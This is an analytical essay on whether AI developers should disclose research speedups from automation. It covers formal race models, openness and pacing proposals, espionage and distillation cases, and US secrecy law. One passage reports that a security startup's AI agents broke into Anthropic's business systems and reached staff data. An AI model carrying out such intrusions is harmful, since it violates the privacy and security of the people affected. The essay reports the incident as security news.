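Defenders of openness also argue that citizens can't demand restraint if they don't know how fast AI is improving. But citizens who do know may demand unwise measures. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), the think tank IFP warns that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned policies such as broad bans on new data centers. IFP still recommends that companies publicly share information about automating their research, because a prepared government is less likely to panic.

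The last claim is that developers can't agree to slow down without shared facts. A company that limits its own speedup needs to know that its competitors are doing the same. Inspectors could check this and tell the parties whether everyone had complied, without publishing any figures. Agreements therefore give developers a good reason to open their records to inspectors, but a weaker reason to make them public.

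### A model in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

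A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that there are two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the added 0.01 chance of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1/2. The two effects cancel at s = 1/2, so both teams accept a 50% risk of disaster. With n teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

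If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care because they will probably win anyway. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, a team with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if the leader's safety is at most Δ/e. With a gap of 0.1 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and accepts a 90% risk of disaster to stay in front.

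The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak, because otherwise a strong and careful team wins. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams take large risks if their capabilities are close. Making capabilities public is safer than each team knowing only its own only when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the fourth row.

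Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer that measures its speedup learns more about its own capability, and publishing the result shares this knowledge with its rivals. In the second row, measuring adds 33 percentage points of risk and publishing adds 9. Taken literally, the model is a stronger argument against measuring speedups than against publishing them. This is hard to accept as advice because a developer that doesn't know how fast its models are improving can't prepare safeguards in time. The model leaves this out because teams in it always know exactly how safe their AI is.

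It also compares scenarios in which all teams have the same kind of information. A developer that publishes its speedup while its rivals stay silent is instead more like the laboratory in Ding's model of warnings.

### When the leader can lose

The result that publication is dangerous depends on an assumption that even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are two competitors' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first wins with probability

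exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)).

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. With an advantage of 0.2, the stronger side wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

In this version, publishing capabilities leads competitors to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, and to cut safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close. If luck matters a great deal, the second effect is weak, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning only slightly. Public information is then safer than private information, where each competitor knows only its own capability. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information only when m rises above about 6. But having no information, even about one's own capability,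 remains at least as safe as having private information.

They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. Each side then bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, which makes it less careful. But weaker competitors have a reason to take more care, because their choices now affect the risk even if they lose. The first effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. AI development is probably a race of this kind, since a company in second place also trains and uses powerful models.

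It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology builds on an existing one and people know how effort turns into progress. Both conditions fit the next language model fairly well. But the market for AI models has no set end point, so a small advantage is worth less than in a race for a single prize.

AI research speedups could change this. If a small lead compounds because better models do better research, the company slightly ahead today may become almost certain to win. Decisiveness would then rise as automation advances, and publication would be safest early on. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also conclude that public knowledge seems beneficial in the early, uncertain stages, though they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. But a developer also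 has the most reason to hide a growing speedup then.

### When developers can respond to each other

In both these models, each competitor chooses its safety level once and can't reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

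Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both keep pace with safety research instead, profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth. If it also brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off at the slower speed once that risk exceeds 5% a year.

Each firm would still like to race while the other holds back, because its profits would grow without the loss a racing rival causes. But each is deterred because the other will notice and race to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race if the risk of disaster is low enough, and that racing can't last if the risk is high. In between, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

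Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace. If a firm can hide its capabilities for six months before deploying them, it can switch from half speed to full speed and gain a lead of three months' full-speed progress before its rival sees anything. A longer delay makes this more tempting, and an AI research speedup would make the hidden lead larger.

This result supports openness, but it assumes that firms can watch each other and respond, and that they agree on how dangerous racing is. A firm that thinks the danger is small will race even if it sees its rival holding back.

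*Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper from MIT and Columbia, studies firms that can stop racing but can't resume. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in *Import AI 468*. A firm that stops first takes a risk, because its rival may be the kind that never stops. If firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other more, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof, so neither stops first. Once firms can learn this quickly enough, stopping becomes worthwhile again. A government that makes companies slightly more transparent could therefore do harm, even if full transparency would help.

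*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the motive to race into impatience for profit, disaster harm that falls on other people, and the contest to be first. Disclosure by rivals can change how a developer sees the contest, but it does not affect the other two, which would push a company to go too fast even if it had no competitors.

### What kind of openness

Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, addresses the question more broadly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argues that the effects of openness depend on what a developer reveals. The right-hand column shows how this distinction applies to speedups.

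| What a developer reveals | Bostrom's assessment | Example for speedups |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and code | Brings competitors closer together near the end of the race | The method |
| Capabilities and expectations | Helps society prepare, but may worsen the race | The headline figure, or a forecast |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | A way to check research done by AI |
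| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | A rule for when to slow down |

Bostrom worries mainly that sharing science and code would cost the leader the option of pausing. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead. If its competitors have the same algorithms, it may have to choose between safety and first place. With enough competitors, at least one will probably be willing to skip the work.

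Publishing a headline speedup figure doesn't close the gap in this way, though it can still make rivals try harder. Bostrom adds that openness about capabilities would show a government when and where to step in if it wanted to take control of a leading AI project. This helps the public if the government is trustworthy, but it gives companies another reason to stay quiet.

Safety researchers outside a company benefit more from information about its models than from a figure for how much AI speeds up its research. Bostrom suggests that people deceive themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capabilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. Outsiders could correct this bias, but only with detailed access to the models, which may also reveal the company's methods.

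### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that companies should not build the most advanced AI in secret. He had once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he came to expect them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about secret projects, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed. It would also mean that few people could look for faults in the most capable models, because few would know about them.

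He wanted companies to publish their most important internal measurements and let employees describe how they use AI at work. He also wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have closely monitored access to internal models.

Critics replied that American companies are probably worse at spying on each other than a foreign intelligence service is at spying on them, so secrecy may work against domestic rivals even if it fails against China. They also feared that these measures would show competitors which research directions work, help them raise money and let them train their own models on the outputs. Some worried about misuse, since researchers studying dangerous behavior may need models without the usual refusals. Defenders answered that companies could monitor such a limited group.

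Another reply was that critics should ask how a rule requiring every company to be open would change the industry, not what one company would lose by opening up alone. On this view, openness is harmful if leading companies would otherwise use a comfortable lead to work on safety, and helpful if they would use it to go faster. Defenders also pointed out that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening. The public hears the same claims but can dismiss them as hype until a credible source confirms them.

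Kokotajlo's claim that rivals already race at full speed is a good defense of publishing headline figures, but not of giving away useful technical information, because a company that can't work any harder can still go faster if it learns a better method.

### Sharing internal models and publishing all research

Two proposals from 2026 would use openness to weaken the race by taking away what a developer gains from being ahead. One, internal model transparency, would require a developer to let researchers at competing companies use a new model as soon as the developer starts using it internally.

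Suppose company A has an excellent coding model and company B has better data for training AI scientists. Under the rule, B could use A's model to get more from B's own data, and A could not use its coding lead to overtake B. A would therefore have less reason to build models whose main use is speeding up AI research. The rule would also remove the delay that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Competitors would have the skill and motive to find each other's safety failures.

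The proposal's supporters concede that it would probably speed up the industry at first, because companies that had fallen behind would immediately get better tools. The race would also become tighter, which is Bostrom's reason for opposing the release of code. Coding models earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so companies would keep improving them anyway. Regulators would have to make sure competitors received the real model at a reasonable price, and Chinese developers could ignore the rule unless their government joined it.

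*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for governing AI, goes further by proposing total research transparency, under which developers would immediately publish every algorithmic innovation. No company would gain much of a lead from secret research, and safety researchers everywhere would know how the most capable systems worked. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that competitors could copy the next day.

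The publication rule depends on another part of the plan, an international deal to govern data centers and AI training. If governments can limit how much computing power each developer uses for training, published methods may do little harm. Without such limits, anyone with enough chips could use the published methods to go faster. Inspectors would also struggle to prove that a company had published everything, because a good research idea can fit into a short conversation. They could much more easily check that competitors can use a particular model.

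### Announcing acceleration to argue for slowing down

Some people in the industry publicize acceleration because they want everyone to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the list saved on July 28 had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026).

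IFP reads the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down would help, but notes that it gives no specific justification for any of these claims. IFP found good evidence of increasing automation, but only limited evidence that it was already accelerating AI capabilities. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. The employees may have known more than they could publish, but readers had to trust them on that.

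Anthropic's chief executive was more explicit about acceleration. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was becoming more able to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits with government support, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors did.

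"Drastically" is too vague to check. It could encourage rivals as much as a number would, while giving regulators less information. But Amodei combined the claim with an offer to slow down, which changes what rivals learn from it. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. The three leaders gave up little by doing so, and their support does not show that anyone's research slowed. Still, they publicly welcomed restraint after hearing that AI was accelerating, which would be unexpected if the case against openness were right.

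A model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn suggests why a company might commit to going slower for its own benefit. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm that makes this commitment convincingly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Common rules have a similar effect. The commitment works only if rivals believe it, so a company that wants to set an example has to let somebody check its behavior. Critics have a less flattering explanation for why companies might support a slowdown, which is that government limits could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

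In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law on November 30 that would include independent testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He wrote that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it leads, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His announcements have the same problem, because other companies are eager to match a company prominent enough to make them listen to its warnings.

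This time Amodei offered specific commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Amodei proposes a period of 60 to 90 days for the law. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

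Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He assumes it would take six generations to reach a critical level, so the waits would add up to only twelve weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making AI safe would take many years of slower development. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

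A short wait sets Anthropic back less than a long one, but it is also easier for competitors to copy. Competitors will want to know whether Anthropic keeps its promise, and they can't tell from its products because the restriction applies to internal research. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's records could confirm when it finished training a model and when it first used that model for research, without revealing what the research was.

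## Whether disclosure helps spies

An honest competitor can respond to a published speedup only by improving its own research, but a foreign intelligence service or a thief can also try to steal whatever produces it. The risk of theft gives developers a separate argument for secrecy, and the strength of that argument depends on what a thief would learn from the publication.

### What a publication gives away

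A thief wants to know whether something works, how much it would be worth, who has it and where, and how to do it.

| What a developer publishes | Whether it works | What it is worth | Where it is | How to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | Some proof, if credible | Roughly | Only which company | Nothing |
| Supporting evidence | Strong proof | In more detail | Often which team or type of work | Hints |
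| Method | Readers can test it | Readers can find out | No longer matters | Most of it |

Spies mainly learn from a headline speedup figure how much a theft would be worth. If AI doubles a company's research pace, copying its research tools might do the same for a competitor. The figure's credibility depends on who vouches for it. METR's finding, which it reached after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, is better evidence than a chief executive's remark at a conference.

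Supporting evidence helps a spy more than the claim it supports. If compute records show that a third of a company's chips run AI agents for internal research, a spy knows which team to target. If a developer publishes its method, others can use it without stealing it. Gaps in a document can also help, as METR's table of the evidence it could not discuss gives a spy some idea of which subjects Anthropic considers sensitive.

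*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how officials argued about the same distinctions in 1945, when the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, concentrated on protecting the most advanced technical secrets. His critics thought that even the general outlines would save the Soviet Union time, and the historian Michael Gordin considers them "more right than wrong". But the Smyth Report also gave Soviet engineers a checklist of problems to solve, so it is more like the evidence supporting a headline figure than the figure itself.

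### Ideas and model weights

A thief might want the research ideas behind a model or its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a company can watch for transfers that large from its network. A research idea may fit into a sentence, so an employee can steal it by remembering it. The company may never notice, because it still has the idea.

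*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that spies can most easily pass on simple, abstract ideas, but can also pass on detailed engineering if they can copy enough documents. They would struggle to pass on research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, because researchers acquire it by working with people who have it. Stolen ideas are less useful if progress comes mainly from adding chips.

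Ideas lose value as other people discover them. Suppose a company would take nine months to discover an idea and get it working on its own. If a spy agency takes three months to pass the idea to the company, and the company needs three more to get it working, the theft saves the company only three months. Model weights lose value too, because newer models replace old ones.

Stealing a method and stealing weights also affect a lead differently. Suppose developer A is half a year ahead of B and has a speedup of 2, while B has no speedup. The table shows A's lead in years of progress at B's original pace, assuming B can immediately use what it steals.

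| | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B steals nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B steals the method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B steals the weights | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

B could catch up by stealing A's weights, but A would then pull ahead again. Stealing A's method would keep the gap from growing without closing it, so after six months the method would be worth more to B than the weights. The real difference is smaller, because a model that does research is itself part of the method. If B had enough chips to run A's best internal model, stealing the weights would also give it some of the speedup.

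### What thieves took in 2026

The most extensive recent case involved models' answers rather than weights or research notes. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but said the companies had broken the developers' terms of use and considerably shortened their own development times.

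The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

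American developers had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through over 24,000 fake accounts. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Lawfare doubted that the US government's plan would deter Chinese companies, but the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as developers got better at detecting and limiting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

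Published speedups played no visible part in these campaigns. The companies copied models that were open to the public, and anyone who uses a model can judge how good it is. Z.AI had allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only in late April. A developer can prevent this kind of copying by keeping a model internal, but not by hiding how fast its research runs. Releasing a good coding model may even give others part of the speedup, because anyone who copies its abilities gets a better research tool.

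In late October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had obtained limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but said the intrusion had not compromised model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the same flaws, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. The agents exploited weaknesses in software, and neither company suggested that Anthropic's statements about its progress had helped the agents.

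In the third case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on October 9 and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Meetings there frequently covered proprietary research and nonpublic information about OpenAI's technical progress, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI found the device on September 30, about two days after it was installed. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

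Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer for an AI venture. As of October 19, they had not said what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. His lawyers said he planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return to California. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) gives both accounts. On November 6 he pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). A court later released him on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026), and his trial is scheduled for January (Cedar News, *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero*, 2026).

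Prosecutors have not publicly claimed that published information about OpenAI's progress prompted the alleged bugging. The engineer had worked at the company since July 2025 and could have learned far more from colleagues than from its website. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against another insider, a Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies.

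OpenAI and Anthropic both reassured the public about weights and source code, but not about ideas. A meeting transcript or a recorded conversation could reveal a speedup estimate, or what produced the speedup, without containing any code. The thieves may not have obtained either, and Anthropic's sales and personnel systems are unlikely to contain research plans.

These cases provide little evidence of how a credible speedup figure would affect spying, because they all happened before METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5. They are also a biased sample, because the public hears about operations that somebody detected or, in Cathedral's case, announced. A foreign service that succeeded would not explain how it had chosen its target.

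### Whether a foreign service already knows

Keeping a speedup secret improves security only if a foreign intelligence service is unaware or unsure of the speedup and would act differently if it knew. The strongest objection to secrecy is that a capable service may already know, a point Kokotajlo made about China when he argued against developing AI in secret. The events of October give this objection some support. If a startup's agents could reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts within half a day, a state with more money and patience could probably learn a single number, the size of the speedup. Staff also discuss their productivity with friends and other employers.

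In that case, secrecy would mainly keep the public and allied governments uninformed. An ally that does not spy on American companies has to rely on what they tell it. For example, Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full METR report, so the committee could not read the redacted passages. Withholding them would do nothing for security if a hostile intelligence service already had a copy, though nobody has shown that one does.

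China's intelligence services may know about a speedup that a smaller state or a criminal group does not, and publication would inform them all. Even a capable service may only suspect a speedup, based on a talkative employee or a document that could be fake. The best reply to the objection that spies already know is that confirming such a suspicion can lead a service to redirect effort and money.

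Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a research method worth stealing. The method would be worth $1 billion to the service's government. An operation to steal it costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of success if the method exists. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $60 million, so the service does not try. If a credible publication raises the service's estimate to 90%, the expected gain becomes $180 million and the operation is worthwhile. But a service that already put the chance at 80% would expect to gain $160 million and would go ahead without the publication. With these numbers, publication changes the decision only if it raises the service's estimate from below 50% to above it.

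Supporting evidence can lower that threshold. If the service learns from it which team to target, and this raises the chance of success to 30%, the operation becomes worthwhile once the service thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the method exists.

Confirmation can also make stolen material more useful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how Soviet scientists feared American disinformation, and trusted a stolen bomb design more because two spies had supplied it. A public assessment by METR could similarly persuade a foreign laboratory that a stolen memo about an improbable speedup was genuine and worth months of work. OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumor shows that even an unconfirmed report can redirect a well-funded organisation within days. However, OpenAI was directing its own researchers and agents, not planning a theft.

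This reply is strongest when outsiders have little other reason to think a company is worth robbing. That is no longer true of the leading American developers. Investors value them at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and their executives talk publicly about AI that builds its successors. When the Justice Department announced the arrest at OpenAI, the FBI's director publicly described protecting American work on superintelligence as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. One more speedup figure for Anthropic or OpenAI would probably change little, but the first credible report of a large speedup at an obscure company could make it a target.

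Once METR had reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, foreign intelligence services had confirmation of the speedup. Avoiding confirmation is therefore a poor reason to redact the evidence behind that figure. The remaining redactions can still protect information about where the method is and how it works.

Secrecy can also weaken security. Governments and investors have less reason to help protect a company's research if they don't know how valuable it has become. Secrecy may also give staff a motive to leak. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will matter more to AI spies than it did to atomic spies, partly because penalties are lower in the private sector, but it also lists belief in open-source software as a possible motive. A researcher with that belief might find it easier to justify a leak if the company was hiding a large speedup.

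### How theft affects the leader's margin for safety

If spies do succeed, they reduce the leader's lead, and the leader may then spend less on safety. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* bases this argument on the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. There, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its capability gap over the second team divided by enmity. Theft narrows the gap, and discovering the theft may increase enmity. These invented values show both effects:

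| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| After the theft | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| After the leader discovers it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

The study concludes that people who care about AI safety may have reason to oppose espionage even if they don't mind which side wins. Anthropic's policy gives this argument some support outside the study's model, because a theft that removed the company's lead would also end its commitment to delay potentially dangerous development.

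The study also describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high, a competitor that is far behind may take extreme risks because it has no other chance of winning. Stolen information would give it a better chance and therefore a reason to be more careful. The study's judgment, which does not come from the model, is that the added enmity would outweigh this benefit.

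One reader of the study also pointed out that a developer can relax and spend time on safety only if it knows it is ahead. If everyone kept their progress secret and nobody spied successfully, the leader couldn't know this and might cautiously assume that its competitors were level with it. Secrecy would then preserve its lead, but the leader wouldn't dare to use that lead to work on safety. A credible exchange of headline figures could solve this problem without revealing any methods.

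Measures against spying can also reduce safety. Strict background checks may turn away good researchers, who can then join a less careful competitor. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he then built missile systems for China.

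## Government classification and the atomic precedent

A company can keep secret how much AI speeds up its research by not publishing the figure, but it can decide to publish at any time, and it can't stop an outsider from working out the figure independently and disclosing it. A government may want to prevent both kinds of disclosure. American law offers several tools for this, though lawmakers designed none of them for AI research.

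### Ordinary classification

The American government classifies most of its secrets under an executive order, a directive from the president to federal agencies. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets designated officials classify information if they can describe how its release would damage national security and if it belongs to a listed category, such as military plans, cryptology or scientific matters relating to national security. Information about a large speedup in AI research would probably fit the scientific category.

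Private companies also have protection because officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that somebody produces for it. If Anthropic's staff use the company's own records to estimate how much AI speeds up its research, officials can't classify the estimate under this rule. If a federal agency tests Anthropic's models and makes an estimate, officials can classify that one, but Anthropic can still publish its own estimate, even if the two numbers are the same.

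A government that paid for the research could classify much more. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Staff in such a program would produce information for the government, so officials could classify the speedup figure, the evidence and the method without a new law.

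### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, goes further. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on their use to generate energy, except what officials have declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to classify it first. The government reads the law as covering even a new bomb design that a physicist thinks of at home, with no clearance and no public money.

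The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program, applied this rule to a private company around 1970. KMS Industries wanted to develop fusion power with lasers at its own expense, but the physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb. The commission let the work continue under a contract that paid KMS nothing and required it to follow the commission's secrecy rules.

Restricted Data doesn't include AI research, except when it concerns nuclear weapons or materials. Congress could create a similar category for AI but would struggle to define it. Bomb design involves materials that few people handle, while AI researchers use the same tools as other programmers, so a definition that covered every technique for speeding up AI research would also cover a good deal of ordinary software work. It would be easy to restrict only the overall figure for how much AI speeds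 up research, but that would protect little that a rival could use.

### Patents, exports and contracts

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government paid for none of the work. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for a cipher device. The government withdrew it after he and his university protested publicly. No secrecy order could cover a figure for how much AI speeds up research, because the figure isn't an invention. An order might cover a research method, but a developer can avoid the law by not applying for a patent.

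Export controls reach further, because the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign citizen inside the United States who isn't a permanent resident. In January 2025 the department issued a rule covering the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though in May it said it would rescind the rule. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. It could therefore probably restrict an unpublished research method fairly quickly, but export controls generally don't apply to published information.

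The government can also require secrecy by contract. A supplier may agree not to publish anything about its work for the Pentagon, and people who receive clearances sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave their jobs. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the required review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

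| Tool | Could it cover a company's own speedup figure today? | Could it cover the method? | What a new law would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No | Only if the government owns, controls or commissions it | Power over what companies produce for themselves |
| Restricted Data | No | Only for nuclear work | A category for AI research, with limits |
| Patent secrecy | No | If the developer applies for a patent | Power over inventions nobody tries to patent |
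| Export controls | Probably not | Yes, with a new rule, while it is unpublished | Power to stop publication at home |
| Contract terms | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | A duty for developers that refuse to sign |

A new law would also need a procedure for declassifying information, clearances for the people who already know it, and perhaps compensation for the companies. It would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, and the closest test so far ended without settling whether such a law could.

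### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance and little scientific training. He worked out from encyclopedias, interviews and visits to weapons plants that radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. He wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

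The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that some passages contained Restricted Data. The magazine refused to remove them, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication on March 9 and granted a preliminary injunction on March 26.

Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the article contained technical information instead of history, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but feared that it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

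While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One in Madison printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, since it had nothing left to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

No higher court therefore ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret. If Congress passed a born-secret law for AI, a developer would cite the Pentagon Papers case and the government would cite Judge Warren's decision, which does not bind other courts. The government would have a much stronger case for keeping secret a method that a rival could copy than a figure for how much AI speeds up research. Warren worried about a weapon that could kill millions, whereas a statement that AI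 makes research twice as fast leads to harm only through several further steps.

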